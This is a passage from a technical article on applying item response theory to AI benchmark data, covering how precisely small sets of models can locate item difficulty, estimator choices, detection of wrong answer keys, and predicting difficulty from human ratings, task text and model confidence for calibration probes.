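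Some columns don't yield finite estimates, whatever their source. If every model fails an item, raising its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. If all the stronger models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, the same happens to its estimated discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that small samples of models make these problems more likely. If every model has a 90% chance of passing an item, ten models will all pass it about 35% of the time, but 100 models will do so only about once in 38,000 times. Testers usually drop such items before fitting, which removes many of the easy items that a calibration probe needs.

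To measure how much information is left, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) averages 4p(1 − p) over the items, where p is each item's pass rate. An item that half the models pass contributes 1, the maximum, and an item that 95% of them pass contributes 0.19. The same average over the models' success rates shows whether the models are too strong or too weak for the items.

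### Fixing the scale

The zero of the scale for ability and difficulty is set by convention, and so is the unit in the two-parameter model. A tester can divide every ability and difficulty by any positive number s and multiply every discrimination by s without changing any predicted probability. In the Rasch model, the tester has to choose only the zero, because fixing the slope at 1 sets the unit.

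Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe two ways to fix the scale: constrain the items or constrain a reference group of models. For MMLU, they gave the reference models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 separately in each of its 57 subjects. An ability of 1 in law therefore can't be compared with an ability of 1 in algebra.

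The reference group should also stay the same over time. If a tester adds ten strong models to the matrix and sets the new average ability to zero, every item's estimated difficulty falls, even though the items are no easier.

### Estimating the parameters

The most direct method is to look for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed results most probable. Let yₘᵢ be the result of model m on item i and pₘᵢ the success probability from the IRT formula. Under local independence, the log-likelihood is

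ln L = Σₘ Σᵢ [yₘᵢ ln pₘᵢ + (1 − yₘᵢ) ln(1 − pₘᵢ)]

Joint maximum likelihood holds the item parameters fixed while it improves the ability estimates, then holds the abilities fixed while it improves the item parameters, and repeats until the estimates settle. Takayama and Shimizu use a version of this procedure and warn that it can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, because the formula multiplies ability by discrimination and both are unknown.

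**Marginal maximum likelihood** avoids estimating the abilities alongside the items. It assumes that they follow some distribution φ, usually the normal curve, and averages over it. Each model then contributes

Lₘ = ∫ P(all of model m's results | θ) · φ(θ) dθ

and only the item parameters remain to be found. The weak point is the assumed distribution. A set of models with many small open-weight systems and a few frontier ones may have two humps.

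The effect of assuming a normal ability distribution varies across datasets. In *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, Lee (2026) fitted 504 datasets from 273 studies twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one. Score reliability usually changed little when the item estimates stayed fixed, but refitting everything produced larger changes in some datasets. The item estimates and the test-takers' scores also didn't change in parallel, so stable scores don't guarantee stable difficulty estimates.

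**Markov chain Monte Carlo** (MCMC) requires a prior distribution for every unknown. The software then draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the priors and the data. The spread of the draws for an item shows how uncertain its difficulty is, which is useful for choosing probe items. Marginal maximum likelihood gives a single best value for each parameter, and the tester has to work out the uncertainty separately. The drawback of MCMC is its computing time, which according to *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns. A two-parameter fit of 40,000 items has more than 80,000 unknowns.

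**Variational inference** also uses priors but replaces the sampling with a much faster approximation. It takes a simple family of distributions, such as an independent bell curve for each parameter, and finds the member closest to the true posterior distribution. Independent curves can't represent correlated errors, and the method often understates uncertainty. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared variational inference with marginal maximum likelihood on an existing set of human responses before relying on it for datasets too large for the older method. This check was sensible, but agreement on human data doesn't guarantee agreement on a small set of AI models.

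*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the **neural pseudo-Siamese estimator**. One small neural network maps a model's identity to an ability, and another maps an item's identity to four parameters: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor and a ceiling. The four-parameter formula combines these outputs into a success probability, and training adjusts both networks to fit the probabilities to the results. The method doesn't assume that abilities are normally distributed, but adding a new item requires retraining.

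Zhou and colleagues fitted it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using only 12 models. It predicted held-out successes and failures with 80% accuracy, compared with 71% to 72% for the traditional estimators. Its separate rankings of the models on two halves of the test data agreed perfectly (a Kendall's τ of 1.00, against 0.97 for maximum likelihood). But that difference in τ amounts to only one pair of models changing places, out of the 66 pairs that 12 models form.

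These results also provide little information about individual items, because each item has at most 12 results from which to estimate four parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of the parameters by refitting random subsets of the items, and the difficulties correlated between 0.74 and 0.95 with those from the full set. But they used the same 12 models each time, so any oddity in those models would affect every fit.

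In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether fits like these recover the true values by simulating data whose true values they knew. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated response matrices under three common IRT models, and applied four estimation tools: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural pseudo-Siamese estimator. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they examined whether each tool could complete the estimation and how well it recovered model rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics.

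The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could finish, but their rankings and item parameters could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Both kinds could therefore fail on a dataset with 40,000 items and 12 models.

### How precisely N models can locate an item

Even a perfect estimator couldn't get much out of 12 results. The best case is a Rasch item and a set of independent models whose abilities the tester already knows. Each model then contributes p(1 − p) of statistical information about the item's difficulty, and the standard error is

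SE(b) = 1 / √(Σ p(1 − p))

Each model contributes the most information, 0.25, when p = 0.5. If all N models have p = 0.5 on the item, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is 2/√N. The last column of the table converts this standard error into a 95% range for the tested model's actual chance of answering correctly on an item chosen to make that chance 50%.

| Independent models | Standard error of b (logits) | Plausible range of true p |
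|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

With 20 models, an item chosen to give a model a 50% chance of passing may actually have a 30% or 70% chance. Halving the error in the difficulty estimate takes four times as many models.

Adding items doesn't make the estimates of item difficulty more precise. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters fell in proportion to 1/√N as the number of models N grew, while the error in the abilities fell in proportion to 1/√J as the number of items J grew. A benchmark with 10,000 items and 20 models can therefore give precise estimates of the models' abilities but imprecise estimates of each item's difficulty. Human testing, by contrast, usually has far more test-takers than items.

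Real matrices fall short of the best case, partly because models far from an item's difficulty provide less information about it. If all 20 models are two logits above or below the item, each contributes only 0.105 to the total information, and the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.69. This often happens when a tester wants hard items for a new frontier model but has mostly older, weaker models in the matrix.

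Many models are also fine-tuned from the same base model or were trained on much the same data, so they fail on the same items for the same reasons. In the MMLU data, models derived from Mistral formed a separate cluster, with a different pattern of answers from other models of similar ability. As a rough illustration, suppose 100 models fall into 20 families of five, and results on an item have a correlation of 0.5 within a family after allowing for ability. The standard formula for clustered samples makes these equivalent to 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent models, and the best-case standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.35.

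One remedy is to remove near-duplicate models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses 114 models, chosen so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so even these models were far from independent.

Choosing items by their estimated difficulty adds another error. An item usually looks extremely hard partly because it is hard and partly because some models failed it by chance. Suppose the 20 models all have ability 0, and the bank's true difficulties vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For an item with an estimated difficulty of 2 and a standard error of 0.69, the best guess at its true difficulty is about 2/(1 + 0.69²), or 1.35. A model with ability 0 would then have a 21% chance of passing it, compared with the 12% that the raw estimate implies. Averaging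 over many such items doesn't remove the error, because it goes in the same direction for all of them.

### Priors and the choice of model

A prior on difficulty makes this correction automatically. It pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly for the items with the least evidence. It also gives a finite difficulty, with a wide margin of error, to an item that every model passed, so the tester can keep that item in the bank.

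Discrimination needs a prior even more, since estimating a slope takes results from models well spread in ability. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that, with only 15 models, a one-parameter fit converged but a two-parameter fit did not, even with a penalty that pulled every discrimination towards 1. The penalty kept discriminations to a reasonable maximum of 1.70, but abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. Taken literally, these values mean that success or failure is nearly certain for almost every pairing of model and item. The ranking of the 15 models barely changed (ρ = 0.986), so checking only the ranking would hardly have revealed the problem. The paper cites a conventional minimum of 200 respondents for a stable two-parameter fit, which few AI datasets reach.

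A Bayesian fit puts priors on all three sets of parameters. A common choice for discrimination is a normal distribution on its logarithm. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this prior puts 95% of its probability on discriminations between about 0.4 and 2.7, though strong evidence in the data can move estimates outside that range. The Rasch model is the extreme case, in which the prior is so strong that all discriminations are equal.

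Items often differ in discrimination, as the tenfold variation in the safety benchmarks showed. The error from assuming equal discrimination depends on the gap between the tested model's ability and the item's difficulty. If an item's true discrimination is 0.5 and the tester assumes 1, the prediction is still right for a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty. For a model two units above it, the tester would predict an 88% chance of success instead of the true 73%. With only a few dozen models to fit the items, Rasch's model or a strong prior on discrimination is still probably the better choice, as long as those models are close in ability to the one under test.

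The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a related approach, generalized linear mixed models, in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). These models are standard in many other fields. The simplest such model has the same formula as Rasch's and treats the item difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which works like a prior.

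Researchers usually use IRT to locate models and items on a scale, while the NIST report is mainly about how accurate a model is and how certain an evaluator can be of that accuracy. It separates benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. The summary, NIST's *New Report*, explains that generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. In tests on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also estimated each question's difficulty, though 22 models are hardly better than 20 for estimating a single question's difficulty.

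### What repeated runs add

A tester with enough budget can skip the other models and run the model under test many times on the same item. Twenty runs on an item with a true p of 0.5 give a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% range of about 0.28 to 0.72. This is almost exactly the precision that 20 other models give in the best case, and it doesn't depend on known abilities, equal slopes or a single dimension of ability. But the estimate applies only to that one model, and 100 items would take 2,000 attempts. The tester should also keep these runs separate from the ones used to score the model's confidence, to avoid the artefact in Juslin's four groups.

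Running each question several times can help separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which a single run can't do. NIST compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task has questions about small tables of data, and the other is to judge whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A well-calibrated model's confidence should therefore vary more across the table questions and stay closer to 83% across the logic questions.

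But repeated runs don't create new respondents. Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying a fixed model again may reduce the noise in its results without adding an independent model. Suppose that models of equal ability still differ in how hard they find a particular item, with a standard deviation of one logit, perhaps because some of them know the software library it uses. For an item near even odds, the standard error of its average difficulty is then roughly

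SE(b) ≈ √((1 + 4/R) / N)

where R is the number of runs per model. With 20 models, one run each gives 0.50 and ten runs each give 0.26. No number of runs can bring it below 0.22, whereas 200 models with one run each would give 0.16. In that situation, even a perfect value of b would predict an individual model's chances poorly, and only runs of that model would reveal its particular strengths and weaknesses.

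### Using probabilities in place of right and wrong

For some models, a tester can read the probability assigned to each option of a multiple-choice question, which gives more information from a single run than a right-or-wrong score. A model that gives the correct option 55% and one that gives it 99% would both normally score 1. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response IRT keeps the difference by using the probability itself in place of yₘᵢ in the log-likelihood. The same fit can include models that have only right-or-wrong scores.

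In the researchers' simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with binary results reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 more binary models did. When the set already included models with probabilities, adding binary models at first increased the error, because the method gave the noisier binary results equal weight. The size of the benefit depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which the researchers chose rather than measured.

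The method also assumes that a model's average probability for the right option equals its average success rate, but the MMLU data cast doubt on this. Takayama and Shimizu had probability records from one leaderboard and correct-or-incorrect records from another, with 22 models in both. The average probability of the right option was systematically lower than the success rate on the other leaderboard, and the estimated abilities shifted with it. When they counted the most probable option as the model's answer, the two sources agreed much more closely.

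Testers can't get usable probabilities from many of the models they now care about, either because the developer doesn't release them or because the model reasons before it answers. In a calibration probe, using a model's probabilities to set the difficulty of its own items would also partly build the result into the test, because the probability a model assigns to its answer is itself a kind of confidence. Probabilities from other models don't have this second problem.

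### Finding wrong answer keys

Low discrimination can be a sign of a wrong answer key, as Hofmann and colleagues found. More able models may even do worse on such an item, because their correct answers are marked wrong. If a tester forces all discriminations to be positive, the item may instead look very hard, and the tester may choose it for that reason.

Wrong answer keys can badly distort a calibration probe. A bank of 1,000 items might contain 160 that are really hard for a strong model and another 40 with wrong keys. The model is marked wrong on nearly all of those 40, so a tester looking for hard items will find 200, a fifth of them faulty. If the model is perfectly calibrated on the sound items and gives correct answers with 95% confidence on the faulty ones, its signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) on the 200 items will be about +0.19.

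Land and Bikel developed a test for such items and applied it to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the 114 models' abilities from items on which better models generally did better, so that faulty items couldn't distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item twice, once assuming that a sufficiently able model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would. They flagged the item if the second fit was better.

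Land and Bikel's test flagged 874 items, of which 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. Of the 200 items it ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys. Ranking items by low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter fit found wrong keys in 95% of the first 100 items, compared with 98% for their test, but in only 72.5% of the first 200. Ranking them by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key found wrong keys in 91.5% of the first 200, so a tester can catch most of the worst errors without IRT.

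One faulty item asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the reference answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Land and Bikel inspected the flagged items and found that many errors came from automatic labelling rules, and that others had carried over from older benchmarks into newer ones.

These precision figures may be too high. Land and Bikel mostly relied on GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong, and it did so by combining the judgments of several strong models. The test and the check on it therefore both depend on strong models disagreeing with the key. If those models share a misconception about an item, a correct key could be counted as an error that the test successfully found.

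An item can also have low discrimination without being flawed. In the MMLU analysis, 121 of 270 high school mathematics items had an estimated discrimination of zero, compared with 5 of 193 items on government and politics. Takayama and Shimizu take this as a sign that the mathematics items were relatively hard and separated these particular models poorly. A person should check a suspicious item before removing it, or the bank may lose the hard items that are most useful for testing strong models. Items that no model solves need separate treatment, because their discrimination can't be estimated from the responses.

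### Checking the fit

You can check whether a matrix is large enough by testing whether the software recovers known values from data of the same shape. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats the fitted parameters as the truth, simulates a new matrix from them, refits it and compares the two sets of values. The average error in logits is more informative here than the correlation. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, even a correlation of 0.9 leaves an error of about 0.44 logits, much the same as in the example with 20 models.

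Parameter recovery assumes that the IRT formula is correct, so it can't show whether real models follow it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* checks this with inversion rates, such as how often a model passes the harder of two items and fails the easier one. Some inversions are inevitable. If a model has a 60% chance of passing one item and a 40% chance of passing another, it will fail the easier and pass the harder 16% of the time. But a much higher inversion rate in the real data than in matrices simulated from the fitted IRT model suggests that the items don't share a single order of difficulty.

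For a calibration probe, the most relevant check is to leave out an entire model. The tester fits the items using the other models, estimates the omitted model's ability from half of its results, and predicts its chance of passing each item in the other half. If the model passes about 30% of the items with a predicted probability near 0.3, and about 70% of those near 0.7, the item bank works for that model. The tester should leave out the strongest available model in one of these checks, since the next model to need a probe will probably be stronger.

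## Predicting difficulty from human labels, human time and task text

A newly written item has no model results, and collecting them is expensive. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of $350 to $500 for running one agent through the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, so running 20 agents would cost roughly $7,000 to $10,000. A tester may prefer to estimate difficulty from something cheaper, such as an expert's rating, the time a person needs, or the text of the task.

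The value of such a substitute depends on how closely it correlates with the difficulty that item fitting would give. If the fitted difficulties have a standard deviation of s, and r is their correlation with the substitute, the part of difficulty that the substitute leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of

s√(1 − r²)

The table shows the results for a bank with s = 1 and Rasch items whose difficulty, as predicted by the substitute, equals the model's ability. The last column gives 4r²/(1 − r²), the number of independent models that would supply the same information if each had a 50% chance of answering the item correctly.

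| Correlation r | Unexplained difficulty (logits) | 95% range of true p | Worth in models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 0.1 |
| 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.7 |
| 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 1.8 |
| 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 17 |

A correlation of 0.56 sounds respectable, but it is worth less than trying the item on two models.

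### Human difficulty labels

Exam boards measure how hard a question is by trying it on people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested whether questions that are hard for people are also hard for language models. They gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, questions from four exam datasets with difficulty ratings from such trials, and fitted a Rasch model to the results.

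| Exam | Questions | Form of the human rating | Rank correlation with difficulty for models | Share of the hardest third for people that over 90% of models pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | Continuous, from over 300 students per question | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | Continuous, from an IRT fit | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | Easy, medium or hard | 0.30 | 25.5% |
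| SAT maths | 1,385 | Easy, medium or hard | 0.39 | 32.2% |

A ceiling effect explains part of the low correlation on the medical exam. About 76% of its questions were easy for nearly every model, which leaves few differences in difficulty for human ratings to match. The fitted difficulties are also noisy because they come from only 21 models. Still, a tester who needs items that a model will fail can't rely on human difficulty here, because models don't fail most of the medical questions that students find hardest. Human ratings are safer for identifying easy questions. On every exam, no more than 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third for people were answered wrong by most of the models.

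*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared Rasch difficulties for six datasets with school grade, expert ratings, question and answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak or absent. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Noise from a small set of models can't explain these results, because the difficulties for each dataset were fitted with results from 4,354 to 5,870 models.

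The number of reasoning steps and answer length can't be carried over to other datasets as predictors of difficulty. The correlation with difficulty was −0.08 for reasoning steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A tester with a new dataset wouldn't know whether long answers go with hard items or easy ones without first fitting some difficulties, which the label was supposed to make unnecessary. The fitted difficulties did carry over to new models. When Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that weren't used in the fitting, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

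Human labels do somewhat better on mathematics. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured difficulty as the share of eight models that failed a problem, without an IRT fit. This measure had a correlation with human-derived difficulty of 0.54 on 500 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 0.35 on 500 problems from HARP, another collection. The HARP figure is probably too low, because the models differ in which problems they fail. Across all possible splits of the eight models into two groups of four, the median correlation between the two groups' difficulty rankings was 0.46 on HARP, compared with 0.82 on the AMC problems.

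### Human completion time

For agent tasks, the time a skilled person needs is a more promising substitute. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks and compared the estimated difficulties with human times for 170 tasks assembled by the evaluation organisation METR. The tasks range from single computer operations to AI research engineering. Difficulty was close to linear in the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81 (a correlation of 0.90). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the expected time by 2.26.

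Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of task length. If the odds of success grow exponentially over the years, ability in logits rises linearly with the date. METR found that the length of task the best models can complete also grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises linearly with the date too. Ability should therefore be linear in the logarithm of task length, and so should difficulty, which is on the same scale as ability. This argument is about the progress of the best models, so we can't infer from it how closely any individual task will follow the line.

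Their equation also runs in the wrong direction for building a probe. It predicts time from difficulty, because they wanted human times for benchmarks that lack them:

ln(time) = 0.82b + constant

The best prediction of b from time comes from a separate regression of b on ln(time). The product of its slope and the slope of the equation above equals R², so its slope is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99 units of difficulty for each unit of ln(time). Rearranging the equation above to solve for b gives a steeper slope of 1.23. For a task that takes eight times the geometric mean time, the separate regression predicts a difficulty 2.07 units above average, while the rearranged equation gives 2.55, which overestimates how hard such tasks usually are.

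An R² of 0.81 also makes human time look more useful than it is, because the tasks differ so much in length. If their difficulties have a standard deviation of 3 units, the part that human time doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 3 × √0.19, or 1.3 units, which is more than the total spread of difficulty in the bank with s = 1. Human time would separate a ten-second task from a ten-hour one very well but would help little in choosing between two tasks that each take an hour.

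Liu and colleagues checked the relation on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where human time is measured as the time to the first solution in a competition. The R² between predicted and actual times fell to 0.45, although 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two. They left out the challenges that no model solved, so the check doesn't cover the hardest ones.

Even a perfect prediction of b would leave the discrimination unknown. In the BRIDGE fit, success fell much more steeply with task length on METR's tasks and SWE-bench than on MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) or GDPval (office and professional work). The same model could therefore have quite different chances of success on one-hour tasks from two benchmarks.

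A tester also can't safely rely on a language model to estimate how long a task would take a person. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated times from the task descriptions, with worked reference points in the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates clustered together and separated the longer tasks poorly. On Cybench, they ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times.

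### Task text, tests and reference solutions

Kordi and colleagues tried one feature of an item at a time. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, used thousands at once. They passed each question through the language model Llama-3-8B and took its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear formula then turns the embedding f into a predicted difficulty:

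b̂ = w·f + w₀

The training procedure replaces b with b̂ in Rasch's model and chooses the weights w that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Because it does not estimate a separate difficulty for each question, the resulting predictor can estimate the difficulty of a question that no model has tried. The data covered 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. The researchers report that the predicted difficulties accounted for the results about as well as ordinary item fitting did, including on held-out data. They then used the predictor in adaptive testing and question generation.

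Coding tasks are a harder case, because an issue report may not mention what the hidden tests check or how tangled the repository is. Ge and colleagues therefore added the tests, the reference solution and the state of the repository. They also trained in two steps. First they fitted a Rasch model to agents' results in the usual way. Then they froze the difficulties bⱼ and fitted a ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

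Σⱼ (bⱼ − w·fⱼ − w₀)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps a formula with thousands of inputs from overfitting a few hundred tasks. Cross-validation within the training tasks sets the strength of the penalty, λ. Rasch's formula then gives p from a new task's predicted difficulty and an agent's known ability.

They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted p than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The baseline in the table gives an agent the same p on every new task, equal to its average success rate in training. For a whole new benchmark, the baseline uses the language model's average and ignores the scaffold. The predictor in that case uses separate ability estimates for models and scaffolds. The oracle is an IRT model whose training data included the held-out results, so no real prediction could be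 expected to match it.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified, new tasks | SWE-bench Pro, new tasks | GSO, new tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, new tasks | SWE-bench Pro, whole benchmark new | GSO, whole benchmark new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embedding of problem statement | 0.755 | 0.726 | 0.695 | 0.776 | – | – |
| Embedding with solution added | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.724 |
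| Rubric ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Embedding and rubric | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The second row shows Truong and colleagues' unmodified method. It did worse than the baseline on GSO, a benchmark about making programs run faster, and adding the reference solution fixed this. Adding the solution didn't help on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. With every source of information, the predictor closed 30% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on new tasks.

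For an entirely new benchmark, the best predictor covered a little under 40% of the distance. Ge and colleagues call these predictions a coarse first estimate, to refine once some agents have tried the tasks. That seems right, and it applies to a tester who needs a probe for a newly written set of tasks.

### What a high AUC leaves open about p

A tester with only one model to probe can't rely on these AUC scores. The baseline has no information about the new tasks and still reaches 0.66 to 0.73, because the data mix strong and weak agents, and strong agents succeed more often. For a single agent, the baseline would give every task the same probability of success, and its AUC would be 0.5. Some of the other predictors' AUC also comes from distinguishing between agents, which doesn't help a tester choose items for one agent.

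AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the predictor underestimates the difficulty of every task in a new benchmark by two logits. A task with a predicted p of 0.50 then has a true p of 0.12, and one with a predicted p of 0.88 has a true p of 0.50, but the AUC is the same as if every prediction were exact. A uniform error like this is quite plausible, since the new tasks may share a source of difficulty that the training benchmarks lacked, such as an unusually strict test suite. If the tester compared a calibrated model's confidence with the predicted p, the model would look badly underconfident.

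Even without a uniform error, predicted difficulties give values of p that are too extreme. For items with a predicted difficulty two logits above a model's ability, Rasch's formula gives p = 0.12. If their true difficulties are scattered around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, the model will pass about 19% of them, because items easier than predicted raise the success rate more than harder ones lower it. A tester can allow for this by averaging p over the likely range of difficulties.

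The predictions are also worth checking on the model itself. Testing it on 50 spare items with a predicted p near 0.5 would estimate its average success rate to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to detect a two-logit error but not a small one. The tester should leave those 50 items out of the probe.

### Rubrics that rate a task's demands

The rubric ratings in the table come from a language model that reads a task and grades it on 15 criteria, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easily someone could verify the work. The ridge regression estimates each criterion's weight from agents' results, so the rater doesn't have to estimate the overall difficulty for an AI agent. A criterion that makes tasks hard for people but not for agents gets a small weight.

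Educational researchers have long had similar rubrics for people. Bloom's taxonomy sorts questions by the kind of thinking involved, from remembering to evaluating, and Depth of Knowledge has four levels, from recall to extended thinking. Kordi and colleagues compared both with fitted difficulty on ARC, a set of school science questions, and found only weak positive correlations. But each rubric gave a single rating, which they used directly instead of fitting a regression. The better results on coding tasks may come more from the regression, and from the tests and solutions the rater could read, than from the criteria.

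On entirely new benchmarks, the 15 ratings predicted difficulty better than the embeddings did, and better than the ratings and embeddings combined. This is probably because a few general criteria mean much the same thing in any benchmark, whereas thousands of embedding values can pick up quirks of the training benchmarks. The finding is tentative because only two benchmarks were held out.

The content of the rubric seems to matter a good deal. On GSO, removing the reference solution from what the rater read lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.728, not far above the 0.710 from the problem statement alone. On Terminal-Bench, the problem statement alone gave 0.789 and all the material gave 0.799, so a tester could skip the extra material there.

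### Confidence as a difficulty signal

A model's own uncertainty is another easily obtained predictor of difficulty. Bao and colleagues tested whether signals from one model predict which problems other models will fail. They excluded that model's own results from the difficulty measure, so that its luck on a problem couldn't create a correlation between its signals and the measured difficulty.

| Signal from one model | Correlation on HARP | Correlation on competition problems |
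|---|---|---|
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Answers change when the problem is reworded | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Answers vary in meaning when the model tries again | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Rating of difficulty for a strong AI model, 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Stated chance of success, reversed | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Uncertainty over the next word, averaged | 0.24 | 0.26 |

For the second signal, the model answers seven versions of a problem, such as a Chinese translation or a dialogue, and the researchers count how many of the 21 pairs of answers agree. On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B answered the original wording correctly. Across the seven versions, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs agreed. Six of the eight models had failed the problem.

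As with that problem, changes under rewording correlated with the other models' failures even among problems the model got right, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.55. The signal therefore reflects more than the model's own mistakes. It also worked on reading comprehension, logic and general knowledge, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.48.

A calibration probe tests the model's stated chance of success, which was among the weakest signals. Several signals were available for only some of the models, so small differences in the table don't mean much, but the gap between stated confidence and answer instability is fairly large on both sets.

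Li and colleagues' results look even worse. They had models rate the difficulty of the exam questions, and on average only 56% of the time did a model rate a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right (67% for GPT-5). They conclude that models lack insight into their own limits. But the prompt asked how difficult the question was for students and included the correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would rate its own chances of answering correctly.

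Even if a model's confidence tracks difficulty well, a tester can't use it to estimate the difficulty of the items that will test that model's calibration. Suppose a model passes 100 items 90% of the time and another 100 items 30% of the time, but states a confidence of 0.9 on half of each group and 0.3 on the other half, so that its confidence is unrelated to difficulty. A tester who treats stated confidence as the probability of success will label the 0.9 items easy and the 0.3 items hard. Mean confidence will then match the tester's estimates exactly, at 0.9 on the "easy" items and 0.3 on the "hard" ones, and it would match them whatever confidence the model had stated.

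The tester would see from the outcomes that something was wrong, since the model passes 60% of the items in both sets. But the tester couldn't tell whether the confidence was bad or the items were badly chosen, because both come from the same number. With difficulties from another source, the tester can see that the model's confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, because it averages 0.6 both on items the model passes 90% of the time and on items it passes 30% of the time.

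Kordi and colleagues similarly object that one model's confidence is a misleading measure of difficulty whenever the model misjudges its own ability. Solution length and changes in the answer under rewording are less directly circular, but they share this weakness. A model with a firm misconception may give the same short, wrong answer to every version of a question, with high confidence each time, and the tester will rate the item as easy. The same could happen if the model under test filled in the rubric.

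Signals from other models avoid the direct circularity, unless those models are closely related to the one being tested and share its misconception. Judging by the correlations in the table, the best of these signals predicts difficulty about as well as two models' results. Getting it for a new item requires running a model on several rewordings, and a tester could use the same number of attempts to run different models on the item instead.

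## Locating a model's ability with adaptive testing

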